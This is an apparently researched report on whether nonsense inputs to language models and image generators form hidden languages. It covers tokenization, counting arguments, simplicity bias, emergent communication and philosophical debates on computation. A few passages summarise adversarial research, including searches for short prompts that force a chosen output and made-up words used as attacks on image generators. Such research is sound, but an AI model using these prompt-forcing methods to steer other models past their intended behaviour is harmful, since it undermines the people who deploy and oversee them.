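# Do the inputs an AI model was never trained on contain other coherent languages? The argument from size and its critics

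## What an unconstrained input is, and what would count as another language

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. An image generator takes in text and returns a picture. Both return something for any text, even text that means nothing to any person. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, draw birds. Their result raised the question, for every model of this kind, of whether such a phrase is an accident, a leftover of human words, or part of a language that nobody designed.

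Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, but the strings a model can accept outnumber that text by a factor with dozens of zeros. Some people conclude that so many remaining strings must contain other languages, and critics reply that nothing in training would have created them. Judging either claim requires deciding what it means for a model to be untrained on an input and what a string would have to do to count as a word.

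### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. These are often pieces of words, and the model treats each one as a single symbol. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the list of units (the vocabulary) reaches the size the developer wants. The tokenizer then cuts any later text by applying the same joins in the same order. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the method in today's models back to OpenAI's GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Common words become one token and rare ones several. The DeepLearning.AI article *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests that "apoploe", for example,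 splits into "apo", "plo" and "e".

The scheme can encode any text. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that vocabularies of this type keep 256 single-byte tokens as a fallback, so a character without its own token is split into bytes. Each token selects a row of numbers from a table, the model's fixed operations transform those rows, and in a language model the last step yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one whatever the input. No string stops the calculation, and the design reserves no output for "this has no meaning". A chatbot can reply that it does not understand, but that reply is an output like any other, which training made likely on some inputs. DALL-E 2 could not reply this way because, as an article in The Conversation pointed out at the time, it always produces some kind of image.

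The input space, the set of all token strings a model can take, is larger than the set of texts a person can type. A tokenizer splits a typed word in one way, although its vocabulary usually allows others. In *51 Ways to Spell the Image Giraffe*, Liu and Kühr counted 51 ways to assemble "giraffe" from existing tokens, from a single token to the five pieces g, i, r, af and fe. They bypassed the tokenizer by feeding tokens directly to image generators, and splits such as "g" plus "iraffe" still produced recognisable giraffes.

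### How large the input space is

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ strings of ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of words. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training the larger of its two models on 33 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10¹³. A text of that length contains at most 3.3 × 10¹³ stretches of ten tokens, one starting at each position. Even if no stretch repeated, the training text would cover only about one string in 3 × 10³³. The share is smaller still with DeepSeek's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token strings.

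Ten tokens is a short sentence. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens at once, and the number of possible strings of that length has more than five million digits. Image generators accept shorter prompts. DALL-E 2 converts its prompt into numbers using CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that matches captions with pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives it a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a limit of 76 per caption, which still allows around 10³⁵⁰ strings. Training data will not catch up with the number of possible inputs. Epoch AI estimates that language training sets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, and at that rate they need more than eight years to grow as much as the number of possible strings does when the length increases by one token.

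Nearly every string is missing from the training text, and so is nearly every sensible sentence. If each position in a ten-token sentence allowed only 100 reasonable choices, there would be 10²⁰ sentences, about three million times as many as the training text could hold. Models handle new sentences all the time, and nobody takes this as evidence of a hidden language. So absence from the training text cannot be what makes an input unconstrained.

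### What training constrains

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A string that never occurs in the training text adds no term to this sum, so pretraining does not directly correct the model's output on it.

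Later stages of training use narrower material. DeepSeek-AI describes fine-tuning on selected examples in fields such as mathematics and coding, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the score for each answer determines how its weights change. The company does this for a set of specialist models and then trains a single model to match their outputs. These stages also correct the model on prompts that somebody selected. CLIP was trained differently, on batches of 32,768 captioned pictures. The algorithm moved the numbers for each caption closer to those for its own picture and further from those for the other pictures in the batch. It made no such adjustment for a phrase that wasn't a caption in the training set.

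Training also indirectly changes the model's output on strings that never occurred in the training text, because every input passes through the same weights. How the output changes depends on what those strings have in common with the training text. An unconstrained input is therefore best defined as one unlike anything on which training rewarded or corrected the model's output, though how unlike it is will be a matter of degree.

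The degrees are easiest to see in single tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often each of the 256 single-byte tokens occurred in the training of Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has not published the size of the training set, so the researchers scaled their estimates to the 36 trillion tokens used to train an earlier generation. They estimated that the line-break token occurred about 10¹² times, and a typical byte from outside the basic English character set about 7 × 10⁸ times. Thirteen byte values that valid text can never contain did not occur. The weights support this, because the table rows for those thirteen are about the same size as padding rows, which no text can select.

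Land and Bartolo likewise reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear signs of never having occurred in training, and call the wider group "under-trained". In the models they examined, the tokens they confirmed as under-trained typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. At those rates, 90 to 99 percent of random ten-token strings contain no such token. Most unconstrained inputs therefore consist of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order.

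Those pieces have already occurred in other contexts. The less common bytes in Qwen3.8 occurred mainly as fragments of rare characters, many of them Chinese. The tokenizer also uses the same bytes for Amharic, which it spells largely byte by byte. Millière (2022) noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that even the bird phrase shares opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

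*Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes an experiment that changed the tokens in benchmark questions without changing the text. The researchers split the questions at random points, much as Liu and Kühr split "giraffe". Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4 percent of its performance on the normal tokens, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7 percent and OLMo-2 kept 73.1 percent. When the researchers split every word into single characters, the models kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent, respectively.

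*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes one mechanism, in which the models' internal layers rebuild the usual word tokens from the fragments, with more difficulty for long tokens than for short ones. The tolerance has limits, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that it varies between human languages.

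A string can therefore differ greatly from the training text in its tokens but produce similar computations in the model. This matters for any argument based on the number of unconstrained strings, because 10⁴⁷ is an upper bound for ten-token strings and the true number may be much lower.

### Five tests for an alternative language

In this report, an alternative language is a set of strings that people cannot read but whose parts have stable effects on the model and combine according to rules. Five tests follow from this definition and from the question of where the strings' structure came from.

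1. Repetition: the same string has the same effect every time.
2. Context: the effect survives a move into another sentence or another style of picture.
3. Combination: the effect of several words together follows by rule from the words and their order.
4. Prediction: new combinations work at the first attempt, without a fresh search for strings that happen to do the job.
5. Origin: the link between string and meaning does not come from a human language.

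Repetition is the weakest of these and sometimes proves nothing. An image generator starts each picture from random noise, so if a string produces birds in most of a hundred pictures, that is some evidence that it means something, provided that other nonsense strings produce birds less often. But a language model with its randomness switched off returns the same text for the same string every time, whether or not the string means anything.

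Tests that use context should not be stricter for invented words than for English ones. The CLIP paper reports that the model could not tell which sense of an isolated word applied. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a construction machine, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. A nonsense word with two readings may be no more ambiguous than "crane". The obvious control is to test English words in the same positions.

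Tests of whether invented words combine can mislead if they borrow English grammar. If an experimenter puts two invented nouns on either side of an English verb, English supplies the order and the relation between them, so success shows only that the nouns work as nouns. A full language would need its own way of marking who does what to whom. Failure is easier to interpret. DALL-E 2's gibberish words did not reliably combine into coherent pictures, which The Conversation took as a sign against a real language. That seems fair as long as English words combine better in the same model.

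Prediction is the most important criterion. Suppose an observer draws up a codebook, a list of which string stands for which meaning, with 20 nouns and 10 verbs. These make 20 × 10 × 20, or 4,000, sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. If the strings belong to a language, the observer can use the codebook and one rule of word order to predict the effect of all 4,000 sentences before running the model. The strings don't form a language if the observer has to search for each sentence separately.

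The test of origin concerns how a string gets its meaning. The meaning itself will nearly always be familiar, because an observer who recognises birds in a picture already has a word for them. English with every letter moved one place along the alphabet is still English, even though few people can read it at sight and it would pass the first four tests with a model that can decode it. Liu and Kühr call every human language a subset of "token languages", and other languages trivially exist in that loose sense. But the odd spellings of "giraffe" that Liu and Kühr report are still English, because they get their meaning from the English word.

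### Smaller claims and three possible answers

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for a small claim as evidence for a large one. A single string with a stable effect may be a curiosity or a security problem. A collection of such strings is a vocabulary if they keep their effects across contexts. It becomes a language only if the strings can be combined and the effects of new combinations can be predicted. Road signs, for example, have fixed meanings but almost no grammar. Whether the strings derive from human words is a separate question, since either a single string or a whole language could. Daras and Dimakis wrote of a "hidden vocabulary" and called their study of its properties very preliminary. Others called it a "secret language", but an article in The Conversation also favored "vocabulary", though only tentatively.

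*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* lists three explanations that circulated soon after the bird phrase appeared: the model's own internal language, patterns of word pieces in the training data, and chance. In general form, these are the three possible answers to this report's question.

On the random-map view, outputs on unconstrained inputs follow no pattern beyond chance. Some strings will still give birds, because every string gives something, but knowing what one string does will not help anyone guess what the next one does. On the inherited-structure view, there is order on such inputs, left over from the human languages and data used in training, so the effects should weaken as an experimenter removes the pieces that resemble human words. On the independent-language view, some unconstrained inputs form languages that do not derive from human ones. The effects of these inputs should persist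 after the resemblances are removed, and new sentences should work without a search.

These views can each be right about different strings in the same model, but they carry unequal burdens of proof. A single clear case would establish the independent-language view, which claims only that such a language exists somewhere in the input space. A failed search counts against that view only to the extent that the search had a fair chance of finding one. Random sampling has almost no chance, because there are 10⁴⁷ strings at a length of ten tokens alone.

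## The case from size: why so many inputs should include other languages

Jorge Luis Borges made a version of the size argument in his story "The Library of Babel", which describes a library that holds every possible book in an alphabet of 25 symbols. The narrator reasons that any combination of characters, however senseless it looks, must have a meaning in one of the library's "secret tongues". His example, quoted in Electric Literature's *Putting Borges’ Infinite Library On the Internet*, is "dhcmrlchtdj". In *Solving the Library of Babel*, Saleem quotes this reasoning and asks what such a meaning could be.

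Nothing in Borges's library determines what "dhcmrlchtdj" means, so a reader can give it any meaning. A model returns a particular output for the string, and an experimenter can check whether that output stays the same when the string appears in another sentence. This makes the modern claim testable, unlike Borges's.

The modern claim appeared in scattered remarks after Daras and Dimakis published the bird phrase in 2022. One commenter in an online discussion argued that gibberish has to map somewhere in the model's space of concepts, and another replied that it could just as well produce noise. Joscha Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, wrote that "random strings can point to consistent regions in the embedding space", meaning the space of numbers in which DALL-E 2 compares texts with pictures. Bach did not conclude that the model had a language. He thought it could associate concepts but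 could not reliably represent the relations between them, which a grammar needs.

### The argument in premises

Supporters have mostly stated the argument in fragments like these, so the premises below are a reconstruction of its strongest form.

1. A model returns an output for every string in its input space.
2. The unconstrained strings vastly outnumber the outcomes that an observer can tell apart, so very many strings share an outcome.
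3. The outcomes fall on the strings in such a way that some sets of strings have stable effects and combine by rule.
4. Any such set is an alternative language if people cannot read it.
5. Therefore the input space contains alternative languages.

The first premise holds by design, the second is arithmetic, and the fourth restates the definition. The argument depends on the third, which does not follow from size. An image generator that returned the same grey square for every unfamiliar string could have as many inputs as DALL-E 2 and still contain no hidden language. Size alone therefore cannot show that other languages *must* exist. It can at most support the claim that they *probably* exist, and only when combined with an account of how outcomes are distributed over strings.

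There are two accounts of why so many inputs should include other languages. The counting version treats the outcome for each string as a random draw, so with enough strings, some sets will behave like a language by luck. The generalisation version relies on the known tendency of neural networks to prefer simple rules, which would extend order from the training data to inputs far outside it. The counting version can calculate the odds this way only if the outcomes for different strings are unrelated, while the generalisation version requires them to be related. A supporter can therefore apply the two accounts to different strings, but can't combine them to make a stronger case about the same ones.

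Unlike the grey-square machine, real image generators can produce clear pictures from gibberish. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* reports that DALL-E 2 returned a crisp, identifiable set of images for "wltlttf", a garbled string from an unrelated neural network. But clear pictures are weak evidence of meaning because, as *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* points out, training had taught the model to produce coherent images for any text. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* offers "garbage in, garbage out" as a possible explanation.

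### More strings than outcomes

The second premise applies the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Similarly, if an observer sorts pictures into a million kinds, the roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens must fall into those kinds, so at least one kind must contain 10⁴¹ strings or more. The principle does not determine which kind that is, or whether the others contain any strings.

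How many strings share a meaning also depends on how finely the observer sorts the model's internal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard designs and training methods, different prompts almost surely produce different lists of the numbers from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same list. At this level of detail, every string has its own outcome. Strings share a meaning only after an observer groups different internal states under a heading such as "birds".

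The proof assumes that the model's numbers are exact, but computers round them. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on this rounding in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes two inputs identically if their numbers round to the same values. Only finitely many prompts of a given length are therefore different to the model, and it can produce only finitely many texts in response. Under a stronger assumption about precision, the total is finite even for prompts of unlimited length.

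The two results are compatible, since Nikolaou and colleagues name rounding as one way to create collisions. Rounding also matters only for strings much longer than ten tokens. An internal state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most about 10³⁶⁹⁹ values, and strings from a 50,000-token vocabulary outnumber those values only once they are almost 790 tokens long.

Strings with similar effects on a model need not look alike. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an input generated to approximate a model's output is generally not guaranteed to resemble the original input. This helps the size argument, because a word for "birds" could lie anywhere in the input space.

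The same kind of counting can work against the argument. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that when prompts are much shorter than answers, some answers have no prompt that makes them likely, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers. With its randomness switched off, a model gives one answer per prompt, so the 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁴⁷ of the possible 20-token answers. The size argument therefore needs broad outcomes, such as "a text about birds", because there are too many exact wordings for each to have its own short string.

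### Counting accidental languages

A small calculation shows how far luck can go. It is an illustration with invented probabilities and does not describe any real model.

Let N be the number of strings that could serve as words. An observer chooses m meanings and a rule for what each ordered pair of words should produce. The observer then assigns one string to each meaning, which is possible in about Nᵐ ways. An assignment counts as a language only if all m words have the right effect on their own and all m² ordered pairs, including a word followed by itself, also have the right effect. In total, m + m², or m(m + 1), outcomes must be right.

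Suppose that each string, whether it is a single word or a pair, gives the required outcome with probability q, independently of every other string. An assignment then succeeds with probability q to the power m(m + 1). Multiplying this by the number of assignments gives the expected number of languages:

Nᵐ × q^(m(m+1)) = (N q^(m+1))ᵐ

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and words of three tokens each, N is 1.25 × 10¹⁴. If the observer sorts outputs into 100 equally likely kinds, q is 1/100.

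| Words in the language | Outcomes that must be right | Expected number of languages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 12 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4 | 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 30 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 42 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 56 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Under these assumptions, an expected number of 3.8 means the chance of at least one six-word language is about 98 percent. The chance of a seven-word language is less than one in 20 trillion. The chance falls so steeply because a seventh word adds only one more string to choose but 14 more outcomes that have to be right.

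Longer words allow a larger language. Each additional token per word multiplies N by 50,000, which makes room for about 2.35 more words. A language of 100 words needs 43 tokens per word, and one of 1,000 words needs about 427. A two-word sentence in the larger language would be 854 tokens long, while a common English word takes one token. DALL-E 2's limit of 76 tokens allows a sentence of two 38-token words, which is enough for a language of 88 words. The formula has no upper limit, so a model that accepted strings of any length should contain accidental languages of any size. The codebook would grow with the language, however, and the critics' main objection starts from that growth.

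The calculation shows that a random map is enough to produce small alternative languages, so supporters of the random-map view should expect some to exist. Finding six strings with 42 correct outcomes in an exhaustive search would not count against their view.

These accidental languages would also be of little use. Six words form 216 ordered sentences of three words. The 42 outcomes that the observer has checked give no information about these sentences, so only about two of them would come out right by chance. The language would therefore fail the test of prediction when someone used it to say something new. If the observer also required every three-word sentence to work, they could expect to find a language of only two words by chance.

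Independence is the assumption most likely to be false. Models rebuild familiar words from unfamiliar fragments, so strings with tokens in common often have related effects. Length also makes strings less independent. Yu and colleagues prove that if a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to every question of equal length that ends in the same token, because the influence of a short piece of text shrinks as the text around it grows. This suggests that two 427-token strings that differ in one token will often have the same effect. If so, counting them as two separate draws overstates the number of chances for another language to appear by luck.

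Dependence can make languages either more common or rarer than the formula implies. If similar strings have similar effects, a rule that works for some combinations may work for others too, which could make languages more common. If most gibberish leads to the same few outcomes, languages could be much rarer. The calculation therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of languages in a real model.

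### How often a short prompt can force an output

The counting version also assumes that some string exists for every meaning the observer wants. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of this assumption on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, language models that are now several generations old. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a string of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

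When the target was the token that actually came next in the text, the search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time across 5,000 cases. On 25 passages, it also tried the 75 tokens that each model already ranked as most likely, and succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. A harder test drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of possible next tokens. For Falcon-7b, the success rate fell to 46.43 percent. Still, some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long the prompt had to be.

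Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. If the next token were assigned to each prompt at random, around 10⁴³ prompts would produce any given target, so all these targets would be easy to reach in principle. The failures on more than half of the evenly drawn targets must therefore come from the limits of the search or from an uneven distribution of outcomes.

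The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. The percentages are minimums, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect such failures by proving that finding the best prompt is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

Other work suggests that outcomes are distributed unevenly. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched for prompts that would reproduce a chosen set of next-token probabilities. They got closer to targets taken from a language model, even one with a different tokenizer, than to targets chosen at random.

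Meyer and colleagues found a similar difference for longer outputs. They optimised one to five lists of numbers, fed these to a model in place of tokens, and checked whether it reproduced a target text exactly. For each number of lists, success stayed high up to a certain length of text and then fell sharply. That length grew roughly in proportion to the number of lists, and it was greater for passages from books than for random tokens. Lists of numbers give an experimenter more freedom than tokens do, so the difficulty of producing random text is not due only to searching among discrete strings.

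*When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, keeps the framework of Bhargava and colleagues and repeats that prompt searches give only a lower bound on what a model can be made to produce. *GenCtrl* (2026) extends the approach to image generators and to conversations with several turns. It also sets a stricter standard, that a user should be able to reach an outcome from any starting prompt. Language models and image generators seldom met this standard on simple tasks.

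These results support the idea in the size argument that many individual outputs have short strings that produce them, but they do not show that the strings are words. Bhargava and colleagues searched separately for each pair of passage and target. They did not test whether a string kept its effect before other passages or whether two strings could be combined. Whether these strings share words or rules is a separate empirical question.

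### Order that spreads beyond the training data

The generalisation version of the argument starts from the fact that trained networks tend to answer new questions sensibly. This is puzzling because a large network can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, and most of them would give useless answers on everything else. Something must favour some of these ways over others, and a leading explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions.

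Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this in a case small enough to examine in full. Their networks received seven binary digits and returned one, so there were only 128 possible inputs. The researchers trained the networks on 64 of these until every answer was correct. There were 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, to fill in the other 64 answers, and the training data ruled out none of them. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the untrained inputs. The networks did much better than that when the rule behind the examples was simple, but they also did poorly when it was very complex.

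To measure complexity, the researchers wrote a function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and checked how far a standard method could compress it. They also weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. Networks with the weaker preference made more mistakes on simple rules, even though the task and the general design of the network were the same.

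The theory behind the result concerns networks with random weights. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f, and let K(f) be the complexity of f. The bound is roughly

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so a uniform choice would nearly always give a complex one. The bias can offset that growth. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet the conditions for such a bound. For instance, the procedure that turns weights into a function is itself short to describe, even when the function is not. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out a gap in this reasoning: the bound implies that if networks are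 biased, the bias is towards simplicity, but it does not explain why they are biased in the first place.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, traced much of the bias to specific components, including the ReLU (an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero), layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside a layer) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). They also built a network without the bias, and its outputs looked like white noise when its weights were random. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2. The sequences were fairly compressible, and replacing the model's activation function made them more or less compressible, depending on the replacement. A tendency towards order can therefore exist before any training, but it depends on the network's design.

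Trained language models show a related pattern. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers first learn how small groups of tokens interact, then move on to larger groups once progress on the small ones levels off. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) agrees that the bias exists in transformers and language models, and also stresses the role of design choices, especially activation functions.

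This evidence makes the pure random-map view less plausible, because a network biased toward simple functions is unlikely to give unrelated outputs for unfamiliar inputs. The support is indirect, though, because the clearest experiments used tiny or untrained networks, and nobody can list a large language model's responses to all its inputs, as Mingard and colleagues could for a network with 128 possible inputs.

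Order is also a much weaker property than language. The grey-square machine is perfectly orderly on unfamiliar strings, and its rule is about as simple as a rule can be. Another simple way to handle an unfamiliar string is to apply what the model has learned about human words, as the inherited-structure view predicts. A language with its own arbitrary vocabulary takes more information to specify. Specifying 1,000 words picked at random from the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token strings takes about 47,000 bits, before adding any rule for combining them. A bias towards simplicity works against functions that contain such a list, unless training has already favoured storing it.

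## The case against: why such structure would be surprising

Networks are biased towards simple rules, so a network is unlikely to store an arbitrary list of words unless something in training favours the list. Critics of the size argument doubt that anything does. They also suspect that the order in a supposed hidden language would come from the person looking for it, who can choose the strings and keep searching until some fit.

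### Nothing rewards strings for agreeing with one another

A language needs many strings whose effects fit together, so each word has to keep its meaning when combined with the others. Human speakers keep meanings consistent by correcting misunderstandings and teaching the language to children. Pretraining does nothing similar for gibberish, because it never compares the model's output on one nonsense string with its output on another.

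Researchers in a field called emergent communication study what happens when such a reward does exist. They train two or more networks to solve a task by exchanging symbols that start with no meaning. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed one network an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. A second network had to identify two of these properties by asking two one-symbol questions, and both networks received a reward when the second network's final guess was right.

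The pairs learned to identify every training object, but with 64 symbols each, the answering network mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. On objects left out of training, the questioning network got both properties right only 25.6 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing. Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols raised this to 38.5 percent, but the symbols still had no fixed meanings. They gained fixed meanings only when the researchers limited the answering network to four symbols and erased its memory between questions, which raised the score on new objects to 74.4 percent.

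Later experiments also produced codes that worked but were not built from reusable parts. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained networks to communicate how many dots a picture contained. The networks were about 95 percent accurate on one to five dots, but each number had its own message, with no parts that recurred in other messages. For larger numbers, the sender typically reused the message for five.

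Some training conditions do favour words that combine. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, had networks compare the bounciness and friction of balls in short videos, using messages with two positions and five possible symbols in each. During training, Kaszyński repeatedly replaced the receiving networks with untrained ones, so the code had to be easy to learn from scratch. In 54 percent of 80 runs, one position came to stand mainly for bounciness and the other for friction, compared with 20 percent of runs without the replacements. With four senders, each watching part of the video, this split emerged in all 80 runs.

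*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why languages become more structured as new learners acquire them. A learner who encounters only a fragment of a language can rebuild the rest only if the language has structure, so the structure survives. The same seems to hold for language models communicating with each other. In an experiment described in *From Signals to Structure* (2026), their signals at first named whole objects, then acquired reusable parts as the language passed from one generation of agents to the next. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents changed their language only under pressure to communicate more effectively.

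Kharitonov (2020) concludes in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* that agents are unlikely to develop words that combine if they gain nothing from combining them. Nonsense prompts have no task, partner or next generation of learners. Critics argue that if words often fail to combine even when networks are rewarded for communicating, there is little reason to expect words that combine where there is no reward.

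Supporters can reply that networks often behave in an orderly way on inputs they were never trained on. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained a sender network to describe objects with two to four properties and a receiver network to reconstruct them. They held back 10 percent of the possible combinations from training. When the range of objects was large enough, the networks communicated almost perfectly about the held-back combinations. Increasing the variety of objects helped even when the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed, so the number of examples did not explain the result.

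The reply works, but it supports a weaker claim than the existence of a hidden language. Every property value in the held-back objects had occurred in training, so the networks were combining familiar material. When Mihai and colleagues tested numbers outside the training range, the order extended to them only crudely, with every large number treated as five. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that success on new combinations did not depend on having separable words. Only four of 141 experimental settings showed a significant correlation between the two. In one code that was over 99 percent accurate on new objects, two of the three symbols each stood mostly for one property, and the third resolved ambiguities in both. A model can therefore respond sensibly to new strings without a vocabulary that anyone could list.

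Each experiment examined only the single code that a group of networks converged on. A low success rate per code does not rule out a language somewhere in the input space, so the critics need a separate objection to that possibility.

### The codebook can hold all the order

According to the earlier calculation, a random map should contain a few six-word languages. Critics can accept this and still ask how much of the order in such a language comes from the model.

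Suppose again that an observer picks m words from N possible strings, and that each of the m(m + 1) required outcomes has probability q. The expected number of languages is at least one only if

m log₂ N ≥ m(m + 1) log₂(1/q)

The left side is the length of the codebook in bits, or the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify which string stands for each meaning. The right side is the number of bits in the table of right answers the language must reproduce. So luck alone can be expected to supply a language only if the codebook is at least as long as the table. The figures below use the same 50,000-token vocabulary and 100 equally likely kinds of output as before.

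| Words in the language | Tokens per word | Bits in the codebook | Bits in the table of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 281 | 279 |
| 7 | 3 | 328 | 372 |
| 100 | 43 | 67,121 | 67,103 |

Of the three, only the seven-word language would almost never arise by chance, and its codebook is too short to contain the answers. The codebooks for the other two are about as long as the answers, so the observer could have written the answers down directly. Similarly, a given telephone number probably appears somewhere in the digits of pi, but stating its position takes about as many digits as the number itself, so pi is no use as a telephone directory.

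Philosophers have disputed a related question about what it takes for an object to run a program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that an observer assigns computation to the wall, and that it is not a physical property of the wall.

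Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) sets out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before criticising it. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, so an observer can define seven different states, one for each minute. To make the rock run a program that alternates between A and B, the observer calls states 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and states 2, 4 and 6 "B". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the program requires. The same method works for any program of this simple type, which takes no input.

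Putnam's rock is an imperfect comparison for hidden languages, because his observer decides what each state of the rock means, while someone testing an image generator chooses the strings but not the pictures they produce. A six-word accidental language would therefore be a real fact about the model. The codebook objection is that this fact would be uninformative, because an observer with so much freedom to choose strings could find such a language in a random table too.

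Chalmers's main reply to Putnam is that a program covers what would happen in other circumstances as well as what did happen. Putnam's labels describe only one seven-minute run. They don't establish what the rock would have done if disturbed at 12:03, or if started in a state that never occurred in that run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still treats this as the natural reply. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, disputes it but does not try to defend Putnam's full conclusion. The requirement is easy to apply to hidden languages, because an experimenter can give the model a different string and look at the result.

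Chalmers also shows that the requirement is not enough on its own. If an object contains a clock, which moves reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, an observer can label the combined states so that they match a simple program, including the parts the program doesn't use. He therefore adds requirements about the program's internal parts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in neural networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an observer can match any network to any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as needed. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Their translations still predicted with 100 percent accuracy how an algorithm for the task would respond when the researchers swapped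 internal states between sentences.

These cases set no limit on how much of the computation the translation can do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of someone who wants to use a waterfall to choose chess moves. They would have to translate each chess position into a state of the water and translate the resulting state back into a move. Any program able to do this would almost certainly be solving the chess problem itself, and the waterfall would contribute nothing. The remedy is to accept a translation only if it is too weak to solve the problem alone. Sutter and colleagues found that a perfect match needed less complicated translations as training progressed, which suggests that such a limit tracks something real.

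Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a further standard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network can run an algorithm even under a contrived translation, but they think the description explains little unless it predicts what the network will do in new situations.

The objection does not apply to a codebook that meets this standard. In the earlier example, 20 nouns and 10 verbs form 4,000 sentences. With three-token words, the codebook takes about 1,405 bits. If the observer sorts each sentence's effect into one of 100 equally likely kinds, the table of right answers takes about 26,600 bits. Freedom in choosing the words could make roughly 211 of the sentences come out right by luck. If all 4,000 did, nearly all of the order would have to come from the model. The length of the combination rule also counts, but a rule such as "noun, verb,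 noun" adds very little.

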